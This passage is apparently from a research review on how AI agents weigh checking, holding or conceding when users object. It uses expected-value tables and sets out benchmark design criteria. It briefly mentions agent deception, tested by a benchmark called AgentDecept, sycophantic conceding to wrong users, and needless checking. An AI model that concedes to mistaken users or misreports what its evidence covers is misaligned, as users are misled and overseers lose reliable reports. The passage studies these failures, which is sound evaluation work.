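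In another experiment, the model had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could test the format first or run its code without testing and see whether it worked. A version trained by trial and error always tested first, even when the penalty for running the code was small. A version that was also given probabilities for each format varied its approach with the penalties and earned a reward of 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the first version.

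The scoring leaves out the stakes. A wrong answer earns zero whether it wastes ten minutes or leads to the deletion of an important table. Retrieval also carries no penalty when the final answer is wrong, even though it made the user wait.

### The same rule in the library example

The experiments in *Calibrate-Then-Act* don't include objections, so this example applies the paper's rule and is not one of its findings. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time after inspecting the installed library, and the discount factor for the delay is 0.9. Inspecting is then worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The assistant should inspect if this is higher than its chance of being right when it chooses the likelier answer without inspecting.

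| Situation | Accuracy of the better direct answer | Value of inspecting | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has objected | 0.90 | 0.81 | Keep the answer |
| The habitual objector disagrees | 0.87 | 0.81 | Hold |
| The ordinary user disagrees | 0.53 | 0.81 | Check |
| The user reading the code disagrees | 0.90 | 0.81 | Concede |

These decisions are the same as in the earlier calculation in minutes. Under the rule, checking is better when *q* is between 0.19 and 0.81, compared with 0.20 to 0.80 before.

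To apply the rule, the assistant needs confidence estimates that take the objection into account. If the developer calibrated the assistant only on conversations without objections, its confidence might still be 0.90 after the ordinary user objected. The assistant would then compare 0.81 with 0.90 and never check.

The developer would have to use conversations in which users objected, and separate the users who could see the facts from those who couldn't. The model's stated confidence alone may not be enough, because recalibration can't separate right and wrong answers given with the same confidence. In Basta and colleagues' tests, models were usually very confident even when they were wrong.

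### How to test whether an agent checks well

A good test should include both right and wrong users who object in the same words, so that it can measure how well the agent tells them apart (discrimination, or *d′*). It should also include runs with no objection, to show whether the objection itself made the agent check.

The test should also include claims that the available tools can't settle. If one tool call can settle every problem, as in Bronder's tasks, an agent that always calls a tool will look careful. When the tool would return the same result whoever was right, as with the customer search that showed only the first match, the agent should ask the user or say what it doesn't know.

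Tests should vary the effort of checking separately from the harm a mistake would cause. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents, has tasks that limit checking. In one, the user asks which trip has the fewest photos in emails from Melissa, and the agent may search the emails only once. It can still read photos stored on the computer, but these may not match the ones in the emails. The task tests whether the agent honestly reports what its evidence covers.

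Finally, the score should include the value an agent loses by choosing the wrong response. Suppose the three library users each make a third of the objections. As before, a mistake wastes ten minutes, and a check takes one minute and is right nine times in ten.

| Policy | Correct when the user is wrong | Correct overall | Average loss in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 100% | 50% | 5.0 |
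| Always concede | 0% | 50% | 5.0 |
| Always check | 90% | 90% | 2.0 |
| Choose according to *q* | 90% | 89% | 1.4 |

Always keeping the original answer would score best on a test where every user is mistaken. If a test counted only correct answers, always checking would score best, even though it loses about 0.6 minutes more per objection than choosing according to *q*. That difference is 29% of the total loss, but it would shrink to about 3% if a mistake lost 100 minutes, so a test with only high-stakes cases would barely penalise needless checks.

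The score should depend on what the agent could have known. An agent that keeps its answer when a habitual objector disagrees has chosen well, even on the rare occasion when that user is right. The designers can calculate the best choice because they decide how often each kind of user is right.

Researchers also need to check their scoring software. In one of Pagadala and colleagues' preliminary tests, a wrong hint seemed to reduce the number of correct answers from 154 out of 400 to none. The model had answered every question correctly, with and without the hint, but the software had rejected answers followed by a source marker, which the prompt had told the model to include.

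The next table shows which parts of this design the studies above contain.

| Study | Right and wrong users | Claims that a check can and can't settle | Different costs of checking | Different stakes | Score for lost value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waqas and colleagues | Wrong only | No | No | No | No |
| *XYEval* | Wrong only | No | No | No | No |
| *The Price of Agreement* | Both, but not scored separately | No | No | No | No |
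| Bronder | No users' claims | Partly | No | No | No |
| Pagadala and colleagues | Both, as guesses | Partly | No | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues | No users' claims | No | Partly, through limits on calls | No | Partly |
| Sun and colleagues | No users' claims | No | Only in the instructions | No | Partly |
| *Calibrate-Then-Act* | No users' claims | No | Yes | No | Partly |

None of these studies varies the harm from a mistake, and those that vary the resources needed for checking have no users who object. *The Price of Agreement* could provide part of the missing evidence without new experiments if full records of its runs exist. A reanalysis could count how often the agent used a tool before replying to a bare objection, with separate counts for objections to right answers and to wrong ones.
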